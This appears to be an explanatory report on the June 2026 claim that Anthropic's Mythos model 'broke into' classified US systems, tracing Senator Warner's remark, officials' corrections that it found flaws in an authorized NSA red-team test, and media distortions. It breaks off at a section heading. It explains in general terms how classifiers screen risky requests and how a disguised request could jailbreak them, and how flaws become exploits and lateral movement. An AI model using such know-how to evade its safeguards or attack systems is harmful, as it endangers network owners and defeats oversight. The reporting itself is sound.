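# Anthropic's Mythos and the vulnerabilities found in classified US government systems, June 2026

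## Mythos, Project Glasswing and classified networks

In June 2026 the public learned that Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic, had found security flaws in classified US government computer systems. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia was the first to speak of it, saying at a June 11 hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours and citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). On June 23 a US official gave a narrower account to the Associated Press, which ran it as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Intelligence agencies had run the model against their own systems as a test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026), and the official did not say that the model had exploited the flaws in the hours it took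 to find them. On June 12 the government had also barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, including Mythos, and the company responded by switching them off for all customers.

### The model and its versions

Mythos is a large language model, like the Claude chatbots that Anthropic sells. Such models learn patterns from very large amounts of text and computer code. With access to tools, they can also run programs, read the results and decide what to try next, over many steps and with little supervision. The Next Web describes Mythos as built to find software flaws, but Anthropic's program page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, presents it as a general-purpose model whose security skill is a by-product of its programming skill. If Anthropic is right, other companies' models should gain the same ability as they get better at writing code. Anthropic predicted in early June that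 many would have it within six to twelve months.

Anthropic announced the first version, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the reasoning. Many software flaws survive for years because few people have the expertise to find and use them. Mythos Preview reduced the need for that expertise, and it had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, so it chose to let defenders use the model first. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also judged Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before, so the evidence does not come only from Anthropic, which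 has an obvious interest in describing its product as too powerful to sell.

Two months later Anthropic considered its safeguards good enough for a public release. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different protections. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that screen each request. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions never triggered this switch. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity classifiers, and the company rated it as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

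| Version | Release | Who could use it at release | Main protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | Selected organizations | Restricted access |
| Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | Organizations that already had Mythos Preview | Restricted access; cybersecurity classifiers lifted |
| Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | The general public | Classifiers that pass risky requests to a weaker model |

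One layer of filtering therefore separated public users of Fable 5 from the abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release in April. Anthropic has since restored access to Fable 5 and released newer versions. *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the latest.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the program through which Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos. Members use the model to search their own software, and open-source software that many others rely on, for flaws they can repair before attackers find them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for this work and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected members to use the model to scan code, test finished programs without seeing their source code, and run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks that show how someone could exploit a system's weaknesses.

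The program began with 12 named participants, including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations, which Anthropic did not name, also had access. A source told Axios in April that the NSA was one of them (*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*). On June 2, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic put the initial group at roughly 50 and announced about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. This brought the total to about 200 nine days before Warner spoke, but the new organizations had to meet security requirements before they could use the model.

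By then the first members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic wrote that the slow part of the work was now checking the findings, reporting them and getting repairs installed. Any government agency that uses such a model on its own networks faces the same difficulty, because the networks stay vulnerable until the flaws are fixed. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move into the Cyber Verification Program, a larger scheme with three levels of access.

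### From a flaw to a break-in

Much of the confusion over the June test comes from mixing up related terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that someone could use to do what the system is meant to prevent. An exploit is a working method for using that flaw.

Suppose an office keeps its files on a shared server. A backup program runs on that server with full administrator rights, and any employee can use it to restore a lost file. The programmer left out a permission check, so the program will also give employees files they aren't allowed to read. A tester reading the code might find this vulnerability in minutes, but that doesn't show it can be exploited on this server, because another protection may block it or the office may have turned off the restore feature.

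Next the tester writes an exploit, in this case a request for the file that holds the administrator's login details, and revises it on a spare copy of the server until it works every time. To use it inside the network, the tester logs in to the real server as an ordinary clerk, runs the exploit, takes the login details and enters other machines that accept them. Security specialists call this last step lateral movement. It can fail even when the exploit works, because the other machines may demand a second proof of identity or someone watching the logs may notice the odd request.

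Anthropic has published a real example of the middle of this sequence. Mythos Preview found several vulnerabilities in the core of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, and combined them so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. The example involves a single machine and doesn't show what an attacker could then reach from it. Warner's phrase "broke into" suggests the whole sequence, including entry into other systems. By saying that the model found vulnerabilities, the official committed the government only to the first step.

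If the tester in this example has the owner's permission, the tester is part of a red team, a group that attacks its own organization's systems so that the organization can repair them. An intruder may take the same steps without permission, but usually starts with less, because the owner can give a red team time to work, as well as accounts and documents that an intruder would have to steal.

A jailbreak instead targets the AI model's safeguards. If someone asks Fable 5 to write the exploit for the backup program, a classifier should catch the request and pass it to the weaker model. If they disguise the request so well that the classifier misses it and Fable 5 complies, they have jailbroken the model without breaking into any server. Anthropic concedes that it probably cannot prevent every jailbreak and aims to make them slow and costly. The dispute that preceded the June 12 order was about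 a reported jailbreak, not a break-in at any agency.

### How classified networks differ from the internet

The US government runs separate classified networks for different levels of secrecy, including SIPRNet for information graded Secret and JWICS for Top Secret intelligence. Each has its own computers, usually in guarded rooms, and only people with the right security clearance may use them. None has a route to the public internet. When classified traffic shares a long-distance cable with other traffic, special devices encrypt it before it leaves the building. Files moving from one level to another go through a controlled gateway that inspects them and blocks anything outside the rules. People often call this separation an air gap, though it depends partly on the gateways and encryption devices working correctly.

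An attacker on the internet therefore has to get into the network before any software flaw inside it becomes useful. In 2008, a flash drive plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East carried hostile code into both classified and unclassified networks of US Central Command. An attacker could also bribe an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery. Even then, the attacker has to control the code without a live connection and find a way to get the stolen information out.

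A red team that starts inside has none of these problems, because someone has already given it a connection and very likely a user account. Its results measure the network's internal defenses and reveal little about the barriers that keep outsiders out. A model that finds flaws from inside has therefore not shown that a foreign hacker with the same model could reach those systems from abroad. Internal defenses still matter a great deal, partly because spies and disloyal employees also start inside. Classified networks also run much of the same commercial software as everyone else, and they often receive fixes later because staff must carry each update across the air gap. Administrators who trust the separation may also tolerate weaknesses that they would fix at once on a machine connected to the internet.

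The separation also applies to the AI model. A model that runs on a company's own servers cannot reach a classified network, so testers must either run a copy inside the network or bring a copy of the target out to the model. Government agencies have experience with the first arrangement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025, and that Anthropic has no access to its technology once it is deployed in a national security system. Anthropic also cannot directly see how the department uses the model, so it may know little about a test that an agency runs on its own premises.

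### The agencies and officials

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and sets security standards for the government's classified systems. Finding vulnerabilities in those systems is part of its ordinary work. US Cyber Command defends the armed forces' networks and attacks those of adversaries. Both belong to the Department of Defense, and they have shared a leader since Cyber Command began work in 2010. General Joshua Rudd now holds both posts, and Warner identified him by title as the source of his information.

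Warner, a Democrat, is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA and receives secret briefings from it, but he made his remark in an open hearing of the Senate Banking Committee. *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) records that he and five other senators protested in March against the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Representative Andrew Garbarino, a Republican from New York, chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, whose responsibilities include the security of civilian government networks. He is involved in these events because his committee attended a live demonstration.

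### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By then the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, had declared Anthropic's products a danger to its supply chain. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and within days Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the first designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second by two votes to one, as reported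 in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that a "supply chain risk" does not require bad intent, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying that Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive sabotage. As a result, Anthropic cannot hold Pentagon contracts and defense contractors cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work, but other agencies may go on using it, much as MeriTalk described in April after an earlier pair of split rulings. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case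 Next?*, judged that the court would probably agree.

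## Senator Warner's statement and its correction

### The exchange with Bessent

Warner cited the NSA's experience with Mythos to support an argument he had made publicly eight days earlier. On June 2 President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a government review of the most advanced AI models before release and directed the Treasury Department to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for flaws, confirm which ones were real and help decide which repairs should go out first. Participation in both the review and the clearinghouse was voluntary for companies.

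Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent testified to the Senate Finance Committee the next day, and Warner questioned him about the order. Warner said that having "only a voluntary regime" would put the banking system and national security at risk. He also called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Bessent replied that the only change was a tighter deadline for the clearinghouse, which the earlier draft had set at 90 days, and that the order "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety." Warner repeated that the draft he had seen was "stronger than strictly voluntary" on industry's role in cyber defense, then moved to another subject. The two men may have had different drafts in mind, and the exchange does not show which of them was right.

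In April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had already met with major US banks to discuss Mythos. That helps explain why Warner talked about the model and a spy agency's use of it in front of a committee that oversees banks.

### The hearing on June 11

The hearing had little to do with classified networks. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists an open session at 10 a.m. in the Dirksen Senate Office Building with four witnesses: Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group; Sarah Myers West of AI Now, a research institute; and David Feith and Will Rinehart of two think tanks, the Hudson Institute and the American Enterprise Institute, respectively. No one from the NSA or Anthropic testified, so the witnesses probably could not check what Warner told them.

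The committee's leaders had other concerns. The Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing Focused on Affordability* (2026) describes the hearing as about small businesses, consumer protection, everyday costs and staying ahead of China. The committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) records that Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, focused on financial risk and keeping advanced AI chips out of China.

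PBS offered a public live stream of the hearing alongside an article by Huamani (2026), *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*, but few people seem to have noticed Warner's remark at the time. Five days later, CUSO Magazine, a trade publication for credit unions, covered the hearing in *Senate Banking Committee Holds Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The article quotes Scott and Warren at length, along with a letter in which a credit union association asked Congress not to take a "stringent stance" on regulation. It does not mention Warner or the NSA.

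### What Warner said

The Associated Press quotes one sentence from Warner, who said Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours," and cited the head of the NSA and Cyber Command as his source.

Virtual Uncle's newsletter article *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* quotes a longer version of Warner's statement. Warner begins, "We do need to have them put pedal to the metal," where "them" presumably means American AI companies. He continues, "And Mythos, thank God it was Anthropic," and recalls that the head of the NSA and Cyber Command "came and said" the sentence about classified systems. After an ellipsis in the newsletter's quotation, Warner concludes that the country won't solve the problem if it relies on "a less ethical CEO" and on "plain voluntary testing alone."

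The newsletter cites no transcript, and the committee's hearing page has none, so "thank God it was Anthropic" is less certain than the sentence about classified systems. The newsletter does quote Warner as saying "this tool," words that appear in the Associated Press's version but not in The Economist's earlier one. It therefore probably had a source other than the magazine, perhaps the recording, which is some reason to trust the quotation. On the other hand, Virtual Uncle also credits Warner with comparing AI to encryption, a powerful technology with narrower uses. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* prints a very similar line just after citing The Economist, so the comparison may have been the magazine's rather than Warner's.

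In the longer version, Warner never says that the NSA was running a test. The only testing he mentions is the kind that companies do voluntarily. The Associated Press wrote that he had "briefly mentioned the testing," but it wrote this after an official had explained what had happened. The Bridge Chronicle's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Breached 'Almost All' Classified Systems in Hours* goes further and reports that Warner himself claimed the model breached the systems during an authorized exercise, but his quoted words don't support that.

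Warner's argument makes more sense if he knew that Mythos had found the vulnerabilities in a test. If he had believed that it attacked the NSA from outside, it would have been strange for him to be grateful that the model belonged to Anthropic. The government had learned what Mythos could do from a company that chose to hold the model back. Another company with an equally capable model might release it, and the June 2 order would not prevent that. Warner therefore wanted testing before release to be mandatory, which is how The Next Web and others understood him.

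Supporters of the order could answer that Anthropic took part in the NSA's work with Mythos voluntarily, and that the work produced the kind of warning Warner wanted. Warner would presumably reply that this depended on the company's goodwill. Because Anthropic cooperated, the case of the classified systems can't settle a disagreement about companies that might not.

It is also unclear in what setting Rudd spoke to Warner. Virtual Uncle describes a private exchange, while The Bridge Chronicle says Rudd was briefing lawmakers. The words "came and said" fit either account. If Rudd was giving a classified briefing, Warner may have been unable to add detail in an open hearing, and may still be unable to.

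### From The Economist to "NSA confirms"

The government issued its order against Anthropic's models the next day, June 12. On June 14 The Economist published an article about the order by Shashank Joshi, its defense editor, who used Warner's remark to indicate how powerful Mythos was. Readers on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, copied out the sentence containing the remark. In it Joshi identified Warner as vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee and reported what Rudd "had told him." The quotation was accurate, but the sentence gave new readers little context. It omitted the name of the hearing, Warner's argument for mandatory tests, and how the NSA had used Mythos.

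Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* notes that the article drew little attention at first. Attention grew about a week later, on the weekend of June 20 and 21. Black & White Path, in *NSA Director Claims Anthropic’s Mythos Cracked Nearly All Classified Systems in Hours*, traces the surge to June 21, when a well-known account that follows AI posted the quotation on X as a large "Breaking" card. Other accounts, including that of the betting site Polymarket, passed it on. The Black & White Path article contains several errors, so its account of who posted first may not be reliable, but other sources agree about the weekend.

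People also changed the wording as they shared it. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* found users writing "NSA confirms a breach," and Virtual Uncle describes a widely shared screenshot captioned "BREAKING: NSA confirms." The NSA had confirmed nothing. The posts presented Warner's recollection of what a general told him as an official announcement, and "breach" suggested an intruder. Other early posts understated the claim by referring to "classified test systems," a phrase Warner hadn't used.

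News sites picked up the story on the Sunday. Mishra (2026), in *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, dropped "almost" from the headline but kept it in the text. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim. It also paraphrased Warner as saying that Mythos had penetrated nearly every classified system "it was tested against." This much narrower claim may well be closer to what Rudd meant, but Warner did not state that limit.

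*The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (The CyberSec Guru, 2026) reported that, as of June 21, the only public evidence for the claim was one sentence that Warner had relayed secondhand. The NSA had published no incident report or technical bulletin, and nobody had said which systems were involved. Some outlets were describing the episode as a red-team exercise. The article found this plausible but could not confirm it, and advised readers to treat the question as open until someone who knew of the briefing spoke on the record.

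Many readers on Hacker News were skeptical from the start. One pointed out that the last two people to pass the story along, a general and a senator, were not computer security specialists, and guessed that a detailed secret briefing had shrunk to a dramatic sentence. The same commenter suspected Warner of trying to justify unprecedented restrictions that he favored. If the commenter meant the order against Anthropic, the evidence is against this, because Warner spoke the day before the order and was asking for something else. Several readers guessed correctly that someone had placed Mythos inside the networks before it found anything.

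### Joshi's two clarifications

As the quotation spread, Joshi wrote on X that "it would be a mistake to read that literally, I think," according to Straight Arrow News. He said the result "surely" depended on using Mythos with other tools and under particular conditions. He had included the remark to convey the model's potency, "but it was a mistake not to have added caveats." He stood by the quotation itself, and Straight Arrow News agrees that he reported Warner's words accurately.

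This first clarification contained no new information about the NSA. Joshi's use of "I think" and "surely" shows that he was giving his judgment, as an experienced defense journalist, of what must have happened.

Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), published on June 24, attributes Joshi's later update to a US official, who told him that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. The official said the work with Mythos was part of a red-team effort to test the security of internal networks. A commenter on Hacker News copied what appears to be the same update, which also says that Rudd "did use the 'hours, not weeks' wording." Defense One does not include that detail, but the copy agrees with its report on everything they both cover, so the detail is probably genuine. If so, it is the only indication from anyone other than Warner of the words Rudd used.

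The official who gave the Associated Press its narrower account on June 23 was also anonymous. The official said that flaws were found within hours but not necessarily exploited that fast.

### What the officials corrected

The officials' accounts overlap with Warner's claim only in part.

| Point | Warner, June 11 | Official cited by Joshi | Official cited on June 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Not stated | Red team testing internal networks | Test by intelligence agencies, with Anthropic |
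| What Mythos did | "Broke into" systems | Not addressed | Found vulnerabilities |
| Extent | "Almost all of our classified systems" | Not addressed | "Certain vulnerabilities"; share of systems not given |
| Speed | Hours, not weeks | Rudd did speak of hours, not weeks | Found flaws within hours; exploits not claimed in that time |

Joshi's official corrected the people who thought an enemy or a runaway AI had broken into the NSA. It is less clear what the official corrected in Warner's own statement, which does not allege an outside attack. Red teams routinely break into systems, and one could properly report that it had broken into almost all of its own agency's networks. Warner's sentence, as worded, is therefore consistent with every detail of Joshi's update.

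Yet the official said that Warner had misunderstood. Warner could have mistaken a test for an intrusion, though that doesn't seem to fit his argument. He could have heard a result about the systems that the red team tried and repeated it as a claim about nearly all the government's classified systems. "Our" is ambiguous, because it could mean the NSA's own networks or those of the whole government. Or Rudd may have said that Mythos found ways in within hours, and Warner may have taken this to mean that it got in. The official may also have been objecting to how people on X interpreted the sentence, and found it convenient to blame the senator.

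Confusion between finding flaws and exploiting them best fits the rest of the evidence, because the June 23 official drew that distinction. The official's account conflicts with Warner's more directly than Joshi's update does, but Warner could still be partly right. The official did not say that Mythos failed to exploit the flaws, or that the red team failed to do so later with the model's help. The testers could have had a list of flaws within the first few hours and broken into many systems some days later, which would be consistent with everything the officials said. In that case, Warner would have been wrong mainly about the timing.

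The circumstances make a misunderstanding plausible. Rudd took over the NSA in March 2026, when the Senate confirmed him by 71 votes to 29. The CyberSec Guru reports that his career had been in special operations and that some senators, including Ron Wyden, opposed him because he had no direct background in signals intelligence or cyber operations. He may have used "broke into" loosely, so Warner could have quoted him correctly and still misled the public. Warner worked in technology before he entered politics, but he was speaking briefly and wanted to make a point about policy.

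The correction also has weaknesses. The two reports cite anonymous officials who may be the same person, so they aren't necessarily independent. Someone responsible for classified networks has a reason to play down how easily a model found vulnerabilities in them, just as Warner had a reason to make the result sound as striking as possible. The officials are probably right about the setting, since nobody with knowledge of the matter has contradicted them and Axios reported in April that the NSA was among the organizations with access to Mythos. The only public information about how far the model got is Warner's phrase and an unnamed official's careful qualification of it.

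### Answers on the record

No one involved has publicly settled the question. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment when the Associated Press asked in June. In April, the NSA did not respond when Axios asked about its use of Mythos. Rudd does not appear to have commented publicly on the conversation. The advice to wait for someone to confirm the red-team account on the record still technically applies, although the account is now much better supported than it was on June 21.

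Warner seems not to have withdrawn or defended his statement. His best opportunity to do either came on July 21, when he gave a long Senate speech on AI and introduced six bills. In the prepared text, published in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), he refers to his position on the Intelligence Committee in a section on national security, but does not mention Mythos, Rudd or the NSA's systems. He warned that advanced models can "help identify cyber vulnerabilities" and make sophisticated cyber operations easier to automate. This is more cautious than "broke into," and close to the language the official used in June. The change could reflect second thoughts, or only the difference between a prepared speech and a remark at a hearing.

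Warner's policy did not change. One of the six bills, the Secure AI Development Act, would require "mandatory, secure testing" of the most advanced models, improve how government and industry disclose AI-related vulnerabilities, and set up a system for reporting AI safety incidents, modeled on the one in aviation. Companies could choose whether to report incidents, so Warner evidently accepts some voluntary arrangements, though not for testing before release. The case for the bill does not depend on the June anecdote, which may be why he did not return to it. On August 4 he and four other Democrats pressed the administration in a letter about how it judges new models (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

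### Errors that remained

Several mistakes from June are still in circulation, and the most consequential concern dates. Henderson's *NSA chief reportedly says Anthropic's Mythos AI breached classified systems in hours* dates the red-team exercise to June 11, which was the date of the hearing. No one has published a date for the test, and since the NSA reportedly had Mythos by April, it could have taken place weeks earlier. A test on June 11 would look like the obvious trigger for the June 12 order. Black & White Path puts the order after the viral posts, as if public alarm had led to it, but the order came nine days before the "Breaking" card.

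The same article calls the hearing a "closed-door briefing," which makes the remark sound like a leaked secret, although Warner made it in front of cameras. Security Affairs refers to a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing, but Warner was speaking at an open session of the Banking Committee. This error probably comes from the sentence in The Economist, which gave Warner's Intelligence Committee title and no location. It also makes the remark seem more significant, because a considered disclosure about the NSA is more likely at a hearing of the committee that oversees the agency.

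Writers have also confused who said what. Pakistan's Express Tribune ran a short Reuters item about the Associated Press story on June 25, two days after the official's correction. Its subheading attributes the widely quoted words directly to the NSA chief. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* says that Warner "testified" and calls him "another witness." Warner was a member of the committee and, as far as anyone knows, had not seen the test. Articles debunking the story made similar mistakes. The CyberSec Guru at one point has Rudd "testifying" about his agency, and Virtual Uncle refers to "the Rudd testimony," though the general did not testify at the hearing.

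Some attempts to calm readers introduced new claims. Virtual Uncle says the credible reading is that the NSA ran Mythos against replicas of its classified networks, and Black & White Path calls a simulated replica the most plausible scenario. Neither cites a source, and Joshi's official spoke of "internal networks." On Hacker News, one commenter summed up Joshi's clarification as an admission that testers who already had access to the secret networks had worked faster with Mythos. Another objected that this was "not even remotely close" and pasted in the update, which does not say what access the testers had.

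Sofia Rubinson, an editor at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, told Straight Arrow News that people are more likely to react emotionally to definite, dramatic claims and often share them without asking where they came from. She praised Joshi for clarifying his own quotation but said that such corrections "often do not go viral" and may never reach the people who believed the original. She was describing a general pattern, and nobody seems to have counted how many people saw each version in this case.

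The news coverage after June 23 only partly fits her description. Many outlets carried the Associated Press story, and even TechRadar, whose article contained the mistaken "witness," reported that the break-in was part of a controlled exercise. On June 29, IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) described a restricted test and noted that the model had identified the vulnerabilities within hours, but it misquoted Warner as saying "not just within weeks, but within hours."

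## What is known of the NSA's test

Most of what is publicly known about the test comes from one US official, who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press on June 23, 2026. Other reports describe how the NSA used Mythos between April and June, but it is often unclear whether they refer to this test.

### The Associated Press account

The official said that Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies to test Mythos through Project Glasswing. The model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, though it could not necessarily exploit them in that time. The article paraphrases the official throughout, so words such as "certain" may be the reporter's.

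The article does not say which agencies ran the test. The evidence for the NSA's role comes from Warner, who cited its director, and from an official who spoke to Shashank Joshi of The Economist. According to Defense One, the official said the agency's red teams had used Mythos under an authority that came through Project Glasswing. Both accounts connect the work to Warner's remark and to Glasswing, so they very probably describe the same work. The official used the term "red team," while the Associated Press wrote of a "testing exercise."

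Other agencies may have taken part, and "the NSA's test" may have been several exercises rather than one. In April, one of Axios's sources said that Mythos was in wider use within the Defense Department. The Next Web reports that other parts of the intelligence community were also testing it, as was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian government networks.

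Glasswing exists for defensive work, so the link to it makes an authorized test much more likely than an experiment that got out of control. The link also means that Anthropic had agreed to let the testers use the model.

### The Times report and the NSA's earlier work

At about the same time, The New York Times reported that the NSA had lost access to Mythos. California Telegraph's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, a reprint of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, quotes the Times as saying that the tool's skill at finding software weaknesses had "impressed and alarmed" the agency's analysts. RT has an interest in stories that embarrass American spy agencies, but it presents these as the Times's own words. They agree with the official's account, since they concern finding weaknesses and do not mention break-ins. However, the analysts may have formed this opinion over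 weeks of work on many targets, so it isn't necessarily about the classified systems.

The Times reportedly also said that the red teams began inside systems with no connection to the wider internet. If so, the test measured only the networks' internal defenses. Joshi's official also spoke of internal networks. Neither description makes clear what access the testers started with, and an administrator's account would have made the task far easier than an ordinary employee's.

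The NSA had been working with Mythos since at least April. When Axios reported this on April 19, it was unclear what the agency was doing with the model, though other organizations were mostly using it to scan their own systems. About a week later, Bloomberg reported that the NSA was looking for flaws in Microsoft's software. According to eWeek's summary of that report, *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, the agency was comparing Mythos with its other tools and had been impressed by the model's speed and efficiency in early trials. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not say what Mythos had found or whether the NSA already knew of the flaws.

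This may have been a separate project. Searching a commercial product for flaws is different from testing a network, which also has user accounts, settings and staff who make mistakes. The two overlap, though, because government networks run a lot of Microsoft software. A flaw in a product is present on every machine running the same version, so finding one in a laboratory can reveal a weakness in hundreds of systems the testers never touched.

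### Warner's sentence, claim by claim

Warner's sentence contains four claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Claim | Support | Contradiction or limit | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Classified systems" | Warner; the Associated Press headline | The article's text says "highly sensitive and secure" systems | Very likely true |
| "In hours" | Warner; the official cited by the Associated Press | The official applied it to finding flaws, not exploiting them | Likely true of finding flaws |
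| "Broke into" | Warner, citing Rudd | Joshi's official said Warner misunderstood Rudd | Unconfirmed |
| "Almost all" | Warner, citing Rudd | The officials gave no number or share | Unconfirmed, and doubtful if it means the whole government |

There is little dispute that the systems were classified. The official Joshi cites said only "internal networks," but an internal network at the NSA can also be classified. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) describes one such system, NSA Net, which the agency's staff use to communicate.

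The phrase "in hours" is also well supported, because the official repeated it while trying to make the story less alarming. Its meaning depends on when timing began, since setting up the model, getting permission and gathering documents could have taken weeks beforehand. Testers can also run many copies of a model at once. If 50 copies work for six hours, they do 300 hours of work, or seven and a half working weeks for one person. That result would still matter to an agency under attack, which would have only six hours to respond, but it would not show that a single copy works faster than an expert.

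Warner's phrase "not in weeks" implies a comparison with something slower. Rudd may have meant human red teams, which often need weeks to test a large network, or the older tools the NSA was using as a benchmark in its work on Microsoft software. If the agency's staff had previously tested the same systems, it would know how much time Mythos saved and which flaws people had missed. The officials do not mention such a comparison in their accounts.

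The main evidence that Mythos "broke into" systems is Warner's report of what Rudd told him. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* reports that the model showed it could break into systems rapidly during the tests, but this is so close to Warner's claim that it may only restate it. The claim is somewhat plausible because a red team's job includes exploiting flaws as well as listing them. The testers may well have broken into something eventually, but it is much less certain that Mythos did so by itself or within hours.

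The Next Web's statement that there is "no claim that any real system was compromised" is true of the official's account, but Warner's sentence, read literally, is such a claim. The official did not deny Warner's claim outright or say whether the testers had asked Mythos to exploit anything.

"Almost all" is the weakest of the four claims. Classified systems belong to many departments, and a red team would normally need permission from the owner of each one. The NSA is unlikely to have arranged this for nearly every classified system in the government within about nine weeks of Glasswing's launch. It could more easily have tested a selection of its own systems and found flaws in most of them. Alternatively, Mythos may have found a serious flaw in a program that almost every classified system uses, in which case Rudd could truthfully have said that almost all of them were vulnerable. This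 is speculation, but it would explain how a few hours of work could produce such a broad result.

### Details missing from the accounts

The June accounts leave out most of what a security specialist would want to know, though inference can narrow some of the gaps. On June 24, The Next Web noted that Anthropic had not disclosed the findings and that the agencies had said little on the record.

The NSA's test probably took place between April 7, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, and June 11, when Warner spoke. It could have been slightly earlier if the NSA received the model before the announcement.

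TechRadar reports that the NSA tested Mythos Preview, while Defence Industry Europe names Mythos 5. Mythos Preview is more likely, because Anthropic released Mythos 5 only two days before Warner spoke, which left little time for the NSA to run the test and for the result to reach Rudd and Warner. However, the NSA could have had Mythos 5 before its release. The June 12 order named Mythos 5, which may have led some writers to assume that the NSA had tested that version. Which version it was makes little difference to what the test shows about the model's skill, since Anthropic rated the two as roughly equal.

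**Live systems or copies.** Kiteworks' *AI Red Teaming*, a blog post by a company that sells security products, states as fact that Mythos worked against a replica, but neither official said so. A replica would have been sensible, because a failed exploit can crash a machine and an intelligence agency needs its network to keep working. But a replica rarely includes the forgotten accounts, missed updates and improvised shortcuts that build up on a real network, which are often the easiest ways in. The phrase "internal networks" suggests live systems, but it could also describe a secret laboratory copy.

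Mythos could have reached the live machines only if it was installed inside the network. The Next Web reports that the NSA was authorized to use Mythos on classified networks, which makes such an installation more likely, but the article doesn't connect that authorization to this test.

Source code, network maps and lists of installed software make many flaws easier to find. If the testers supplied such material, the few hours they needed would be a poor guide to how long an intruder would take.

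The official did not say how serious the flaws were, how many there were or whether anyone had known of them before. Vulnerabilities can range from a flaw that lets a user crash a printer to one that lets a user read every file on a server. Known flaws would suggest that the agencies were slow to make repairs, while new ones would be better evidence of what Mythos can do. How many of the findings the testers confirmed is also unclear. Other Glasswing members found that checking flaws took longer than finding them, so the list available after a few hours may have contained false alarms.

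A red team normally chooses the targets, sets the rules and decides which leads to follow. In this test, the team may have let Mythos work alone for hours or used it as an assistant while doing much of the work themselves. Anthropic's staff may also have helped. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that about half a dozen of the company's engineers were working inside the NSA, helping it use Mythos and customize it for specialized purposes. The Financial Times's sources did not know whether these engineers assisted in active operations, and whether they took part in this test is also unknown. If the testers used a customized model with Anthropic engineers available to help, other organizations using the standard version might not get the same result.

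### How the setup changes the meaning

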